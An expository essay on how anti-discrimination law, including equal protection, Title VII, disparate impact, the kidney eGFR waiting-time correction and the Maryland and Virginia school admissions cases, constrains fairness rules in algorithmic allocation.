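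Classifications by sex face a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important government interest. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 and men at 21. Oklahoma had supported the rule with figures showing that about 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women had been arrested for drunk driving. Ho and Xiang cite the case to show that using a protected attribute isn't lawful just because it helps with prediction.

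A federal appeals court applied both tests to a scarce resource in *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021). Congress had set aside about $29 billion for restaurants hurt by the pandemic. For the first 21 days, the Small Business Administration would pay only businesses at least 51% owned by women, veterans or people who were socially and economically disadvantaged. It presumed that members of certain racial groups were socially disadvantaged. The money could run out before other applicants were considered.

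Antonio Vitolo, who is white, and his wife, who is Hispanic, each owned half of a restaurant in Tennessee, so they missed the 51% requirement. The court ordered the agency to process their application without regard to race or sex. It found too little evidence that the government was remedying specific past discrimination. It also said the government could have used neutral criteria, such as giving priority to restaurants that had not received pandemic relief.

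Which legal test applies can depend on exactly where a racial classification comes from. In an earlier case, *Rothe Development v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2016), another appeals court upheld a contracting statute that also favoured "socially disadvantaged" owners. Eligibility under the statute depended on whether an individual had suffered prejudice, so the court found no racial classification in it. The presumption in favour of certain races appeared in the agency's regulations, which the court did not review. A designer can likewise introduce a racial classification by setting a default value in a database.

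In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court strengthened the fourth premise. It ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because courts could not measure aims such as training future leaders and because the programmes had no clear end. The Court also rejected Harvard's claim that race never counted against anyone, reasoning that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. This reasoning applies to any allocation with a fixed capacity.

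The hypothetical city could meet one of these objections better than Harvard did, because an optimisation problem lets it state its target exactly and calculate how much each percentage point of permitted gap changes the result. But the Court also repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional, and a precise formula makes it easier to prove that balancing was the aim. Outside admissions, the Court named only two interests that its precedents had accepted as compelling: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing immediate danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

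Members of a majority group can now sue employers more easily in much of the United States. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said an Ohio agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. A lower court required her to show extra evidence that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII sets the same standard for everyone. The Court did not decide whether the agency had discriminated against her.

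### A low ratio is not a defence

An institution might say that it changed its results only to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit. New Haven tried this defense in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about its fire department's promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates passed, an impact ratio of about 0.54. The top scorers eligible for promotion were all white, and the city discarded the results of both this exam and the captains' exam.

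The Supreme Court found that New Haven had violated Title VII by acting because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A low pass ratio was not enough, because the exams might have been job-related and the city might have had no equally good alternative. A city that added group cut-offs merely because its ratio had fallen below 0.8 would also lack a strong basis in evidence.

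How broadly this applies depends on why the firefighters won. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) discusses three readings. On the first, the Court protected the firefighters' reliance on an announced exam they had spent months studying for. On the second, the Court objected to the visible harm to identifiable people. On the third, it distrusted a city government that chose a racial remedy without a court order.

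The first reading gives designers the most freedom, since loan applicants have rarely prepared for the algorithm that evaluates them. The second would reward secrecy, because a bank could avoid creating visible victims by hiding how its model uses race. Xiang rejects that result at a time when the public is demanding more transparency. Under any of the three readings, it is safer to revise a model before anyone has applied than to rerun an allocation after seeing who won.

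### Matching the remedy to the wrong

Strict scrutiny still allows a government to remedy its own past discrimination. Ho and Xiang therefore look to cases on government contracts, where courts have sometimes allowed explicit preferences for minority-owned firms, including fixed price advantages. The government first has to compare minority-owned firms' share of qualified firms with their share of contracts won, and investigate other explanations for the gap. It can then design a remedy no larger than the harm the evidence supports.

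For example, they suppose that Michigan found its preference for the children of former students had disadvantaged minority applicants by an average of 20 points. The university would then have grounds for adding 20 points to those applicants' scores. The size of the disadvantage would determine the number of points, so the university could not choose that number to reach a target share of minority students.

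In the hypothetical city, the correction might differ in size from the one that parity requires. Suppose the city finds from its records that its own past discrimination deprived group B of eight homes in the current round. Returning them would give group A 67 homes and group B 33. The remedy would then be complete, even though the impact ratio would rise only from 0.5 to 0.74, still below four-fifths.

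Kim thinks few institutions could use this approach. Under *Washington v. Davis* a disparity doesn't prove that a government intended to discriminate, and evidence of old motives is hard to find. An agency also has little reason to assemble evidence that its victims could use to sue it. Many biased algorithms also come from careless choices rather than earlier discrimination by the agency that uses them.

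Ho and Xiang accept several of these limits. A hiring model trained on another company's records may reproduce that company's bias, but the agency using the model would struggle to show that it was itself responsible for that bias. They note that *Croson* allows a city to act if it was a "passive participant" in private discrimination, for example by paying contractors who excluded minority firms. But the city must identify that discrimination precisely, which Richmond failed to do.

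They also warned that the doctrine was unstable. The Harvard decision left the remedial interest in place, but the contracting programmes have since come under pressure. In October 2025 the Department of Transportation stopped presuming, in its main contracting programme, that minority and female owners are disadvantaged. Each owner now has to prove disadvantage individually.

Xiang proposes using causal evidence to decide what to correct. The analyst specifies a hypothetical change and estimates how it would have changed the results. Asking whether a woman would have been hired if the company had thought she was a man isolates the company's bias. Asking whether she would have been hired if she had been born male also includes the effects of her sex on her education and earlier career.

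For example, a company might discover that its managers promoted women less often than men with similar records. It could build a model of how the managers judged men, apply it to the women's records and train a new algorithm on the corrected promotions. Xiang argues that this method might count as race-neutral or sex-neutral, even though it uses the protected attribute, because it removes the attribute's effect on past decisions.

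The approach fits a body of law in which courts ask whether a decision was made "because of" race or sex. It also requires the analyst to state assumptions that a court can examine. But those assumptions can determine the result, and because the Supreme Court prefers race-neutral remedies, a court might not accept a correction based on race, however well the analyst had measured the harm.

### Correcting kidney waiting times

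American kidney allocation is an unusually clear test of these arguments. Doctors use a figure called the eGFR to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and a lower number means worse kidney function. A patient not yet on dialysis generally starts accumulating waiting time once the eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time is one of the main factors in who receives a kidney.

For years, common formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same test results. One widely used formula multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. A white patient with a score of 18 accumulated waiting time, but a Black patient whose score would otherwise have been 18 scored 20.9 and did not.

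The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, banned these formulas for its own purposes in July 2022. It also decided to correct existing waiting times. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, since 5 January 2023 hospitals have had to search their records and give affected Black patients the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation.

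Under the policy wording in OPTN (2025), a patient must be registered as Black or African American, and documents must show that an eGFR above 20 would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a board briefing, describes race as the "first criterion" and explains that hospitals would not evaluate a patient registered as white.

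The correction moved many people up the list. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, reports that about 32% of listings for Black candidates received a correction in the first year. By mid-March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review, the correction had reached more than 14,000 patients, and nearly 3,000 of them had since received a transplant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a later study of more than 21,000 corrections, in which the median gain was 1.7 years, compared with an average wait for a kidney of three to five years.

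The same study compared transplant rates before and after the policy. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for the comparison group. Some patients in that group may still have lost places, because moving one patient ahead puts others behind when organs are scarce, and small losses spread over a large group are difficult to detect.

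The policy classifies individuals by race, so Kim's distinction does not clearly protect it, even though the policy removes a bias the old formula created. Ho and Xiang's approach fits the policy much better. The transplant system is remedying a delay its own institutions caused, and each patient receives only the time the old formula took away. The policy sets no target for the Black share of transplants and does not address gaps that have other causes.

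It also comes close to Xiang's ideal of causal evidence. A hospital can recalculate the result of the same blood test without the race adjustment, so the hypothetical change is exact, and nobody has to guess how the patient's life would have gone if the patient had been white. Most allocators can't trace their past bias to a single multiplication.

OPTN could probably have avoided the racial classification by offering a correction to anyone whose score the race adjustment had kept above 20. This rule would cover nearly the same people, since the adjustment applied only to patients whom a doctor or laboratory had treated as Black. It would also help a patient whom the laboratory recorded as Black but the transplant hospital registered as another race. Poff notes that public comments on the policy raised concerns about excluding patients of mixed background. Under strict scrutiny, an equally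 effective race-neutral rule is a good argument against a racial one.

Most lawsuits so far have challenged the old formula rather than the correction. Patients had filed at least ten such suits by October 2024, according to *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024). They sued the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the waiting list, and some also sued hospitals. In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed some claims but found that Randall had adequately alleged discrimination.

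In February 2026, the judge in that case was considering whether it could proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). The same month, a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to pursue a Title VI claim against UNOS (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026).

In another proposed class action, UNOS has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the score, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. If a court accepted this, the remedy would be harder to describe as the network correcting its own wrong. UNOS's defence against Black patients could therefore help a white patient challenge the correction.

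Such a challenger might also cite a Medicare rule on a separate payment scheme for transplant hospitals. According to The Federalist (2026), the rule states that allocation should follow medical criteria in the OPTN's framework and "should not be made on the basis of race". But the waiting-time correction is part of that framework, and the rule does not repeal it.

### Does disparate impact lead to racial balancing?

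The US government now argues that disparate impact law itself causes unequal treatment. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, this liability pushes institutions to consider race and aim for racial balance to avoid lawsuits, even when they did not intend to discriminate.

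The argument depends on how hard it is to justify a disparity. Meeting the four-fifths rule would reduce the hypothetical city's total benefit by 2%. Defending the ranking in court might require years of expert evidence, with no guarantee of success. A cautious official might find it easier to move ten homes from group A to group B. If the government threatened a large penalty for not moving them, it would encourage the city to do what the Constitution forbids.

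Some Supreme Court opinions support this concern. The *Inclusive Communities* majority limited disparate impact claims partly because it feared they would lead to quotas. Justice Scalia had earlier written in *Ricci* that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines rests on the same argument.

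Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law doesn't require anyone to balance numbers between groups. An employer may keep a test it can justify. Otherwise, it must drop or improve the test for everyone, as in the Duke Power case.

Balancing by race is also a poor way to avoid lawsuits. New Haven lost because it reacted to racial results, and *Ames* lets members of a majority sue on the same terms as anyone else. An employer that understands both rules has an incentive to improve its test. Kim points out that *Inclusive Communities* allows housing authorities to be aware of race while they look for neutral solutions.

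The defenders describe the doctrine more accurately, but the government is right that institutions have an incentive to manage a ratio, because that is easier than validating a test. This incentive is a reason to make justification less burdensome and to protect institutions that document a serious search for alternatives. It is a weaker reason to abolish liability, which would also remove pressure to replace tests that exclude people without any benefit.

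Fear of the opposite kind of lawsuit also does harm. Xiang reports that worries about using protected attributes have discouraged companies from measuring bias. A lender that never checks its results by race avoids one legal risk, but it cannot discover a mistake like the one in the kidney formula.

### What is left of the duty

The Justice Department acted on the executive order in December 2025 by repealing the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited unjustified discriminatory *effects*. The Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Transportation, Education, and Health and Human Services have also pulled back from disparate impact.

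In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact rules that agencies had issued under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. Changes to those rules therefore matter more than they might elsewhere. Once an agency repeals its rule, a patient or student harmed by a neutral policy at a federally funded institution can still sue for intentional discrimination under Title VI, but has no disparate impact claim under the statute.

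An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, so disparate impact claims survive under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. The Court has also recognised them for older workers under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Private plaintiffs can therefore sue a landlord or employer over an algorithm even if no federal agency pursues the matter.

Several states have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. California's employment regulations cover discrimination by automated decision systems, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, a few days after the Justice Department repealed its own.

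Colorado tried the broadest approach in a 2024 Act, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, but excluded the use of a system to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Act applied to decisions about housing, jobs, education, loans and health care, among others.

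That exclusion reopened the dispute over the four premises. A company might have read it as permission to use group-specific cut-offs, but a state cannot authorise what federal law forbids. An opponent could object that the Act treated a racial preference differently depending on whom it helped. In December 2025 another executive order singled out the Colorado law, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

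This claim is too broad, because the change that narrowed the hospital algorithm's racial gap also made its predictions more relevant to patients' needs. By contrast, a parity limit on a correct ranking requires the city to act against the estimated gains for some applicants, even though it doesn't make those estimates false.

xAI sued over the Act, and Colorado has since replaced it. Employers and landlords in the state remain subject to Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, so they still have to justify algorithms with unequal effects and avoid sorting people by race to correct those effects.

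## Neutral criteria chosen for their effect on groups

An allocator that is not allowed to sort applicants by race can still sort them by neighbourhood, school or income. This is often reasonable, since a child at a struggling school may have had less chance to show ability. But officials know that these criteria change how much of the resource each racial group receives, and sometimes that is partly why they choose them. The designer then picks the proxy on purpose, unlike with the long-hair rule discussed earlier, which became a proxy for sex unintentionally.

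### Local cut-offs, deprivation indices and reserved places

A school district that uses local cut-offs first sorts its schools into bands by poverty. It then compares each student's test score only with scores from the same band. A student in band *s* qualifies if

score ≥ *t*_s,

where *t*_s is the score at a fixed percentile of that band, such as the 85th. If *t*_s is 230 points in the richest schools and 205 in the poorest, a student with 215 points qualifies from a poor school but not from a rich one.

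An area deprivation index combines census figures on matters such as income, education and housing into one number for each neighbourhood. A city can add a multiple of that number to each resident's estimated gain:

priority = *bᵢ* + *λD*_j,

where *D*_j is the deprivation of neighbourhood *j* and *λ* is the weight the city gives it. The city then houses the people with the highest priority, so the gain a person needs falls as the neighbourhood's deprivation rises.

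Reserved places do not require a formula for need. Each school or area gets a fixed number of places, and applicants compete only with others from the same school or area. The cut-off for each is the score of the last person admitted from it.

All of these rules produce different cut-offs for different places. They resemble group-specific cut-offs, except that everyone in the same place faces the same cut-off, whatever their race.

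### What a proxy costs

The hypothetical city can use neighbourhoods to raise group B's share from 25 homes to 40. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live on the city's deprived east side, and that these proportions hold at every level of gain. The top class then has 35 people on the east side and 65 on the west side. Those on the west side include 60 from group A and 5 from group B. The next class has 37 people on the east side, 5 from group A and 32 from group B.

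The cheapest way to shift homes is to take them by lot from west-siders who gain 0.50 and give them by lot to east-siders who gain 0.40. Each move lowers the total benefit by 0.10. On average it gives group B 32/37 of a home and takes away 5/65 of one, a net increase of about 0.79. In general, group B's increase per home moved is

(B's share of the people who gain homes) − (B's share of the people who lose them).

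Under group-specific cut-offs this is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. Under a neighbourhood rule, some of the homes go to members of A who live on the east side, and some members of B on the west side lose theirs. The city therefore has to move 19 homes instead of 15 and reserve 54 of the 100 for the east side.

| Rule that gives group B 40 homes | Homes moved | Benefit lost | Extra homes for B per unit of benefit lost |
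|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cut-offs | 15 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Neighbourhood, with 80% of B and 20% of A on the east side | 19 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Neighbourhood, with 60% of B and 40% of A on the east side | 29 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Expected gain only | 41 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The last row shows the blind policy that favours people who would benefit less. A neighbourhood rule can do much better, but how much better depends on how segregated the city is. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the neighbourhood rule would do no better.

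These losses measure how well neighbourhood substitutes for group membership. A city that wants to help deprived areas for their own sake would not consider it a mistake to give a home to an east-side member of A. If the city had underestimated how much homes help people on the east side, prioritising those people could also raise the true total.

### Montgomery County's lottery

Montgomery County, Maryland, has four selective magnet programmes for middle-school students, two in science and two in the humanities. In 2013–14, Asian American students made up 14.8% of the county's students but held nearly half of the magnet places. Black and Hispanic students made up nearly half of all students but held less than 15% of the places. These figures come from a court opinion in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026).

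Consultants advised the county in 2016 to compare students with others from similar backgrounds. The county introduced a new process, the "field test", at two programmes in 2018 and the other two in 2019. Under this process, the county considered every fifth-grader instead of only those whose parents applied, and took into account whether a student's local school already had enough able classmates for an advanced class. In 2019 it also began grouping schools into three bands by poverty level and comparing test scores within each band.

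The changes illustrate how imprecise such criteria can be. According to the parents' complaint, the Asian American share of offers at the Takoma Park science programme fell from 45.6% in the three years before the field test to 31.5% in the three years after. White students' share rose by 8.3 percentage points, slightly more than the combined increase of 8.0 points for black and Hispanic students. At the Eastern humanities programme, black and Hispanic students gained 7.7 points and white students 1.1. Because the county changed several things at once, these figures do not isolate the effect of the poverty bands.

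A group of Asian American parents, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in September 2020. By then the pandemic had made it impractical to hold the county's in-person aptitude exam, and officials were planning a lottery. It works as follows:

1. The county reviews the records of every fifth-grader.
2. Students enter the pool if they have top grades in the relevant subjects, read above grade level and score at or above the 85th percentile for schools with similar poverty.
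3. The county draws students from the pool at random until each programme is full.
4. Students in the pool who do not win a place receive enriched lessons at their local schools.

The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) emphasises that test scores have no effect once a student is in the lottery pool. The parents object to how students get into the pool. The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) converts the local cut-offs for the science lottery to a single countywide scale. On that scale, students at the lowest-poverty schools, where many Asian American students are concentrated, had to reach the 93rd percentile in mathematics, compared with the 60th at the highest-poverty schools.

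The trial judge allowed the challenge to the field test to proceed in 2021, reasoning that Asian American students' acceptance rate had dropped. The parents then amended their complaint to attack the lottery, and she dismissed it in 2022. This time she compared the Asian American share of offers with the share of students considered, and found no disparate impact under either the lottery or the field test. She also found no facts suggesting that officials had chosen the lottery for a discriminatory purpose.

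In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal solely on the question of impact. The parents conceded that they could not win under the court's binding earlier decision about a Virginia high school.

### The Virginia precedent

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, known as TJ, is a selective public school run by Fairfax County. In 2019, 71.5% of its students were Asian American. The next year the school board dropped the application fee and the standardised tests, and guaranteed each public middle school in the area places equal to 1.5% of its eighth-grade class. A middle school with 400 eighth-graders would be guaranteed six places.

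The guaranteed places made up about 450 of the 550 in each class, according to Justice Alito's later dissent in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. Applicants from any school could compete for the rest. Evaluators considered grades, an essay and a description of the student's skills, and gave credit for "experience factors" such as low family income or attending a middle school that had sent few students to TJ. They did not see applicants' names or races.

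In the policy's first year, Asian American students were 48.59% of applicants and received 54.36% of offers, according to the appeals court's opinion in Coalition for TJ's *Appendix* (2023). In the previous five years they had received between 65% and 75% of offers. The policy also redistributed places within the group. The number of low-income Asian American students admitted rose from 1 to 51, and Asian American students at middle schools that had rarely sent anyone to TJ received six times as many offers.

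A trial judge compared the results before and after the change and ruled for the parents who had sued. The Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in May 2023. The majority thought the judge had looked only at how Asian American applicants' results had changed, when the legal question was whether the policy burdened them more than other groups. It also found no evidence of discriminatory intent.

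The Supreme Court declined to hear the TJ case in 2024, but on 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear the Maryland case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). The Court will decide whether someone challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of applicants. The parents' brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the county's on 19 January 2027.

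### Worse off than under what?

The conclusion drawn from the Maryland figures depends on the comparison used. The table uses the court's figures for the last year of the field test and the first year of the lottery. It uses the complaint's averages for the three years before the field test began at each programme.

| Programme | Asian American share of students considered, first lottery | Share of offers before the field test | Share of offers, last field test | Share of offers, first lottery |
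|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente (science) | 16.5% | 66.0% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| Martin Luther King (humanities) | 16.5% | 58.2% | 24.3% | 32.0% |
| Takoma Park (science) | 13.2% | 45.6% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.9% | 22.3% |

In every programme, Asian American students' share of the offers was higher than their share of the pool but lower than their old share of the offers. Compared with the last field test, their share of the offers fell at three programmes and rose at one, although the county's lawyers told the Supreme Court that it had risen at two.

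A policy can change who is in the pool, so the pool is not a fully stable baseline. In 2017, when parents had to apply, Asian American students made up 31.7% of Takoma Park's applicants and received 39.3% of its offers, or 1.24 times their share of the pool. In 2019, when every fifth-grader was in the pool, they made up 19.2% of it and received 28.0% of the offers, or 1.46 times their share. By this measure they did better after the change, even though their share of the offers fell by 11 percentage points.

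Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination (2026), a group supporting the parents, point to a similar problem in Philadelphia. The city changed the qualifications for its selective schools, then defended the results by saying that each racial group's share of admissions roughly matched its share of *qualified* applicants. In 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected that defence because the new policy had determined who was qualified.

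A third baseline is the rule officials would have chosen if they had paid no attention to race. Suppose a district has 1,000 students, 200 of them in group C, and 100 magnet places. Group C won 50 places under the old exam, which the district can no longer hold. A lottery with one cut-off for everyone would draw from a pool of 300 students, 120 of them from C, and give the group 40 places on average. The district instead chooses a lottery with local cut-offs. The pool still has 300 students, but only 90 are from C, so the group can expect 30 places.

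| Baseline | Places for group C on that baseline | Effect of the local cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 20 | 10 places better off |
| Previous policy | 50 | 20 places worse off |
| Lottery with one cut-off | 40 | 10 places worse off |

Half the fall from 50 to 30 comes from dropping the exam and half from the local cut-offs. Under a before-and-after comparison, the whole fall counts as an effect of the local cut-offs, while under the applicant baseline there is no harm. Comparing the two lotteries isolates the effect of the disputed choice, but only if the district would otherwise have used a single cut-off. If it would have chosen local cut-offs anyway for educational reasons, its attention to race made no difference and the baseline is 30.

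### Writing the baselines in code

The applicant baseline is the easiest to program. If *K*_g is the number of places group *g* receives, *K* the total, *n*_g the group's number of applicants and *n* the number of all applicants, the constraint is

*K*_g/*K* ≥ *n*_g/*n*.

A court applies this test to the group that has complained, and a policy that passes is protected from the lawsuit. The test becomes much stricter when a programmer applies it to every group as a constraint. The shares on each side add up to 1, so no group can exceed its share unless another falls below it. The constraint therefore requires every group to receive exactly its share, which is parity in allocation, or racial balance when the groups are defined by race.

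The previous-policy baseline replaces *n*_g/*n* with the group's old share of the places. If it applied to every group, the hypothetical city would have to keep giving 75 homes to group A and 25 to group B, even if it discovered that its old estimates were wrong. Judge Heytens of the Fourth Circuit objected that a before-and-after test "creates a floor against which all future policies will be judged". A tolerance would make the test less strict, but the designer would still have to choose which past years to use.

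To use a rule designed without regard to race as the baseline, the programmer has to solve the allocation problem with no group term and save the result, *p*⁰. The constraint is then that no group may do worse than under *p*⁰. Because *p*⁰ already satisfies this constraint and has the highest benefit, the software returns *p*⁰. The baseline is therefore a rule about procedure, which requires the programmer to choose the policy before looking at group shares and not to adjust it afterwards.

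Followed strictly, that procedure would also forbid searching for less discriminatory alternatives. It makes more sense when one policy is obviously best than when several are equally good and the designer needs some way to choose among them.

Some courts compare individuals instead. New York City reserved a fifth of the seats at its selective high schools for a programme that some Asian American students could not enter because of the middle school they attended. The number of Asian Americans admitted rose in some years, but in 2024 the Second Circuit held that the excluded students could still show a discriminatory effect. An auditor could make this comparison by calculating each applicant's chance of admission under the old and new rules. But almost any change in how a scarce resource is allocated lowers someone's chance, so nearly every reform would fail this test unless the challenger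 also had to prove a bad motive.

### Whether motive should matter

The parents' lawyers argue that the applicant baseline lets a government set a racial target and reach it through a proxy without having to explain its choice of proxy. Justice Alito wrote in the TJ case that the Fourth Circuit's approach lets officials discriminate "with impunity" against a racial group that still does better than the others. Somin (2026), whose wife was one of the parents' lawyers in the TJ case, agrees in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the decision invites discrimination.

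A case about Boston's selective schools illustrates their worry. According to the Maryland parents' petition, a trial judge found that three of the seven members of the school committee harboured racial animus and that the committee had chosen its plan precisely for its effect on racial demographics. The challenge still failed because the parents could not show that the group's share had fallen below the court's benchmark. It is hard to see why officials who pick a rule to keep out members of a group should be excused because other members succeed.

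However, a motive test can make the same rule lawful in one county and unlawful in the next, depending on why officials adopted it. It also puts well-meaning officials at risk, since they will know which groups stand to gain when they replace an exam like Duke Power's. The parents in the TJ case had themselves proposed giving weight to underrepresented backgrounds, and said their plan would bring more offers to black and Hispanic students.

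Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination accept that knowing about a racial effect, or hoping to widen access, does not prove a bad motive. They would condemn a rule only if officials chose it *because* it would burden a particular group. But when the number of places is fixed, a plan to give more to one group is also a plan to give less to another. The trial judge in the TJ case treated the two as the same, while the Fourth Circuit did not. Which view the law takes matters a great deal, because lawyers can describe the same decision as either widening access or cutting a group's share.

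An algorithm's development history can make the motive easier to establish. Suppose the hypothetical city's programmer raises *λ*, the weight on deprivation, until group B receives 40 homes. The saved versions would show that the programmer chose the weight to reach that target. If the city had set *λ* from evidence that east-side residents have fewer other places to go, the weight would stay the same even if A and B were spread evenly across the city. Before adopting a rule, a designer can test whether they would choose the same weight if the groups were spread evenly.

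Motive deserves some weight, since otherwise the law would forbid group-specific cut-offs but allow a rule that reaches the same racial target with a greater loss. But people may reasonably care that the neighbourhood rule, unlike those cut-offs, gives an east-side member of A the same chance as an east-side member of B with the same expected gain. The city accepts an extra loss of 0.4 in exchange for this equal treatment.

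Even with a favourable ruling, the Maryland parents could still lose. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that such a ruling could revive their lawsuit, but they would have to connect the lottery to a racial purpose. The trial judge found that the pandemic and a change of leadership separated the lottery from the field test, and the appeals court has not reviewed that finding.

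## Which attributes count

Most of the disputes so far have been about race, but a programmer who writes a fairness constraint has to state which attributes it covers. The constraint cannot cover everything. If every possible group, including groups of one, had to have the same allocation rate, every applicant would need the same chance of a home. Only a plain lottery would satisfy that constraint, even if some applicants stood to gain much more than others. Someone therefore has to choose which attributes to include, and legislators have written several lists.

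### The lists

| Law | Where it applies | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | Title VII's five, plus disability and familial status (living with children under 18) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Title VII's five, plus marital status, age, income from public assistance, and past use of consumer credit rights |
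| EU directives | Employment | Sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
| EU directives | Goods and services, including housing | Sex, racial or ethnic origin |
| Article 21 of the EU Charter | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | "Any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation |

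American employment law also covers age and disability, but through separate statutes. Congress added disability and familial status to the Fair Housing Act in 1988, twenty years after passing it.

Judges can widen a list of protected attributes by interpretation. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex, although Title VII mentions neither. The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more reluctant. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes its refusal to add chronic sickness to the employment directive in *Chacón Navas* and obesity in *Kaltoft*. Obesity is protected only if it amounts to a disability. The Charter's list is open because it begins with "such as", but it does not add to the lists in the directives.

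### One allocator, several laws

The Equal Protection Clause doesn't list protected attributes, so the Supreme Court has sorted classifications into three tiers of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny applies to race, national origin and usually religion. It also applies, with some exceptions, when states classify people by citizenship. Intermediate scrutiny applies to sex and to birth outside marriage. Nearly everything else, including age, disability and wealth, gets rational-basis review, under which the challenger has to show that the classification has no rational connection to any legitimate aim. Governments usually win under rational-basis review.

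Suppose the hypothetical city's formula takes points away from applicants for the reasons in the table below. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply if the city sold the homes on credit. The table gives the main rule under each law and leaves out exceptions and local laws.

| Reason for losing points | Equal Protection Clause | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | EU directives |
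|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Intermediate scrutiny | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Being Muslim | Strict scrutiny | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered in housing |
| Having children | Rational basis | Forbidden | Not listed | Not listed |
| Using a wheelchair | Rational basis | Forbidden | Not listed | Not covered in housing |
| Being over 65 | Rational basis | Not listed | Forbidden | Not covered in housing |
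| Receiving public assistance | Rational basis | Not listed | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Having a criminal record | Rational basis | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

When the city checks results under the Fair Housing Act, it should compare allocation rates by religion, disability and familial status as well as by race and sex. The Act does not cover age discrimination, but a separate statute does if federal money pays for the homes.

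A disparity can also be easier to justify for one attribute than for another. In the 2005 case that opened disparate impact claims to older workers, the Supreme Court ruled against police employees in Jackson, Mississippi. The city had given larger raises to staff with less than five years' service, and most officers over 40 had served longer. The city wanted to match what junior officers could earn elsewhere, and the Court accepted this as a reasonable factor other than age. Under Title VII, the city would have had to show business necessity.

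Because each attribute has its own rule, a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that legal rules generally work as side constraints on a decision, not as quantities to optimise. Software that minimises the sum of the disparities for race, sex and disability could produce a large gap for disabled applicants in exchange for a small one by race, a trade that no statute in the table permits.

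### Why protect an attribute?

A designer who wants to go beyond the legal minimum, or to understand why the lists differ, needs a reason for protecting some attributes and not others. Courts and philosophers have proposed several.

One reason to count an attribute is that some groups have been subordinated because of it. Keswani and Celis contrast two principles from American legal scholarship. Under *anti-classification*, decisions should not depend on the attribute, whichever group benefits. Under *anti-subordination*, the law should break down hierarchies that keep some groups below others, even if that means using the attribute. In the case of race, anti-classification protects every racial group, so as a constraint it leads to a four-fifths rule that applies in both directions. Anti-subordination protects the groups that have suffered because of their race, so it requires only *r*_B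 ≥ 0.8*r*_A, where B is the subordinated group.

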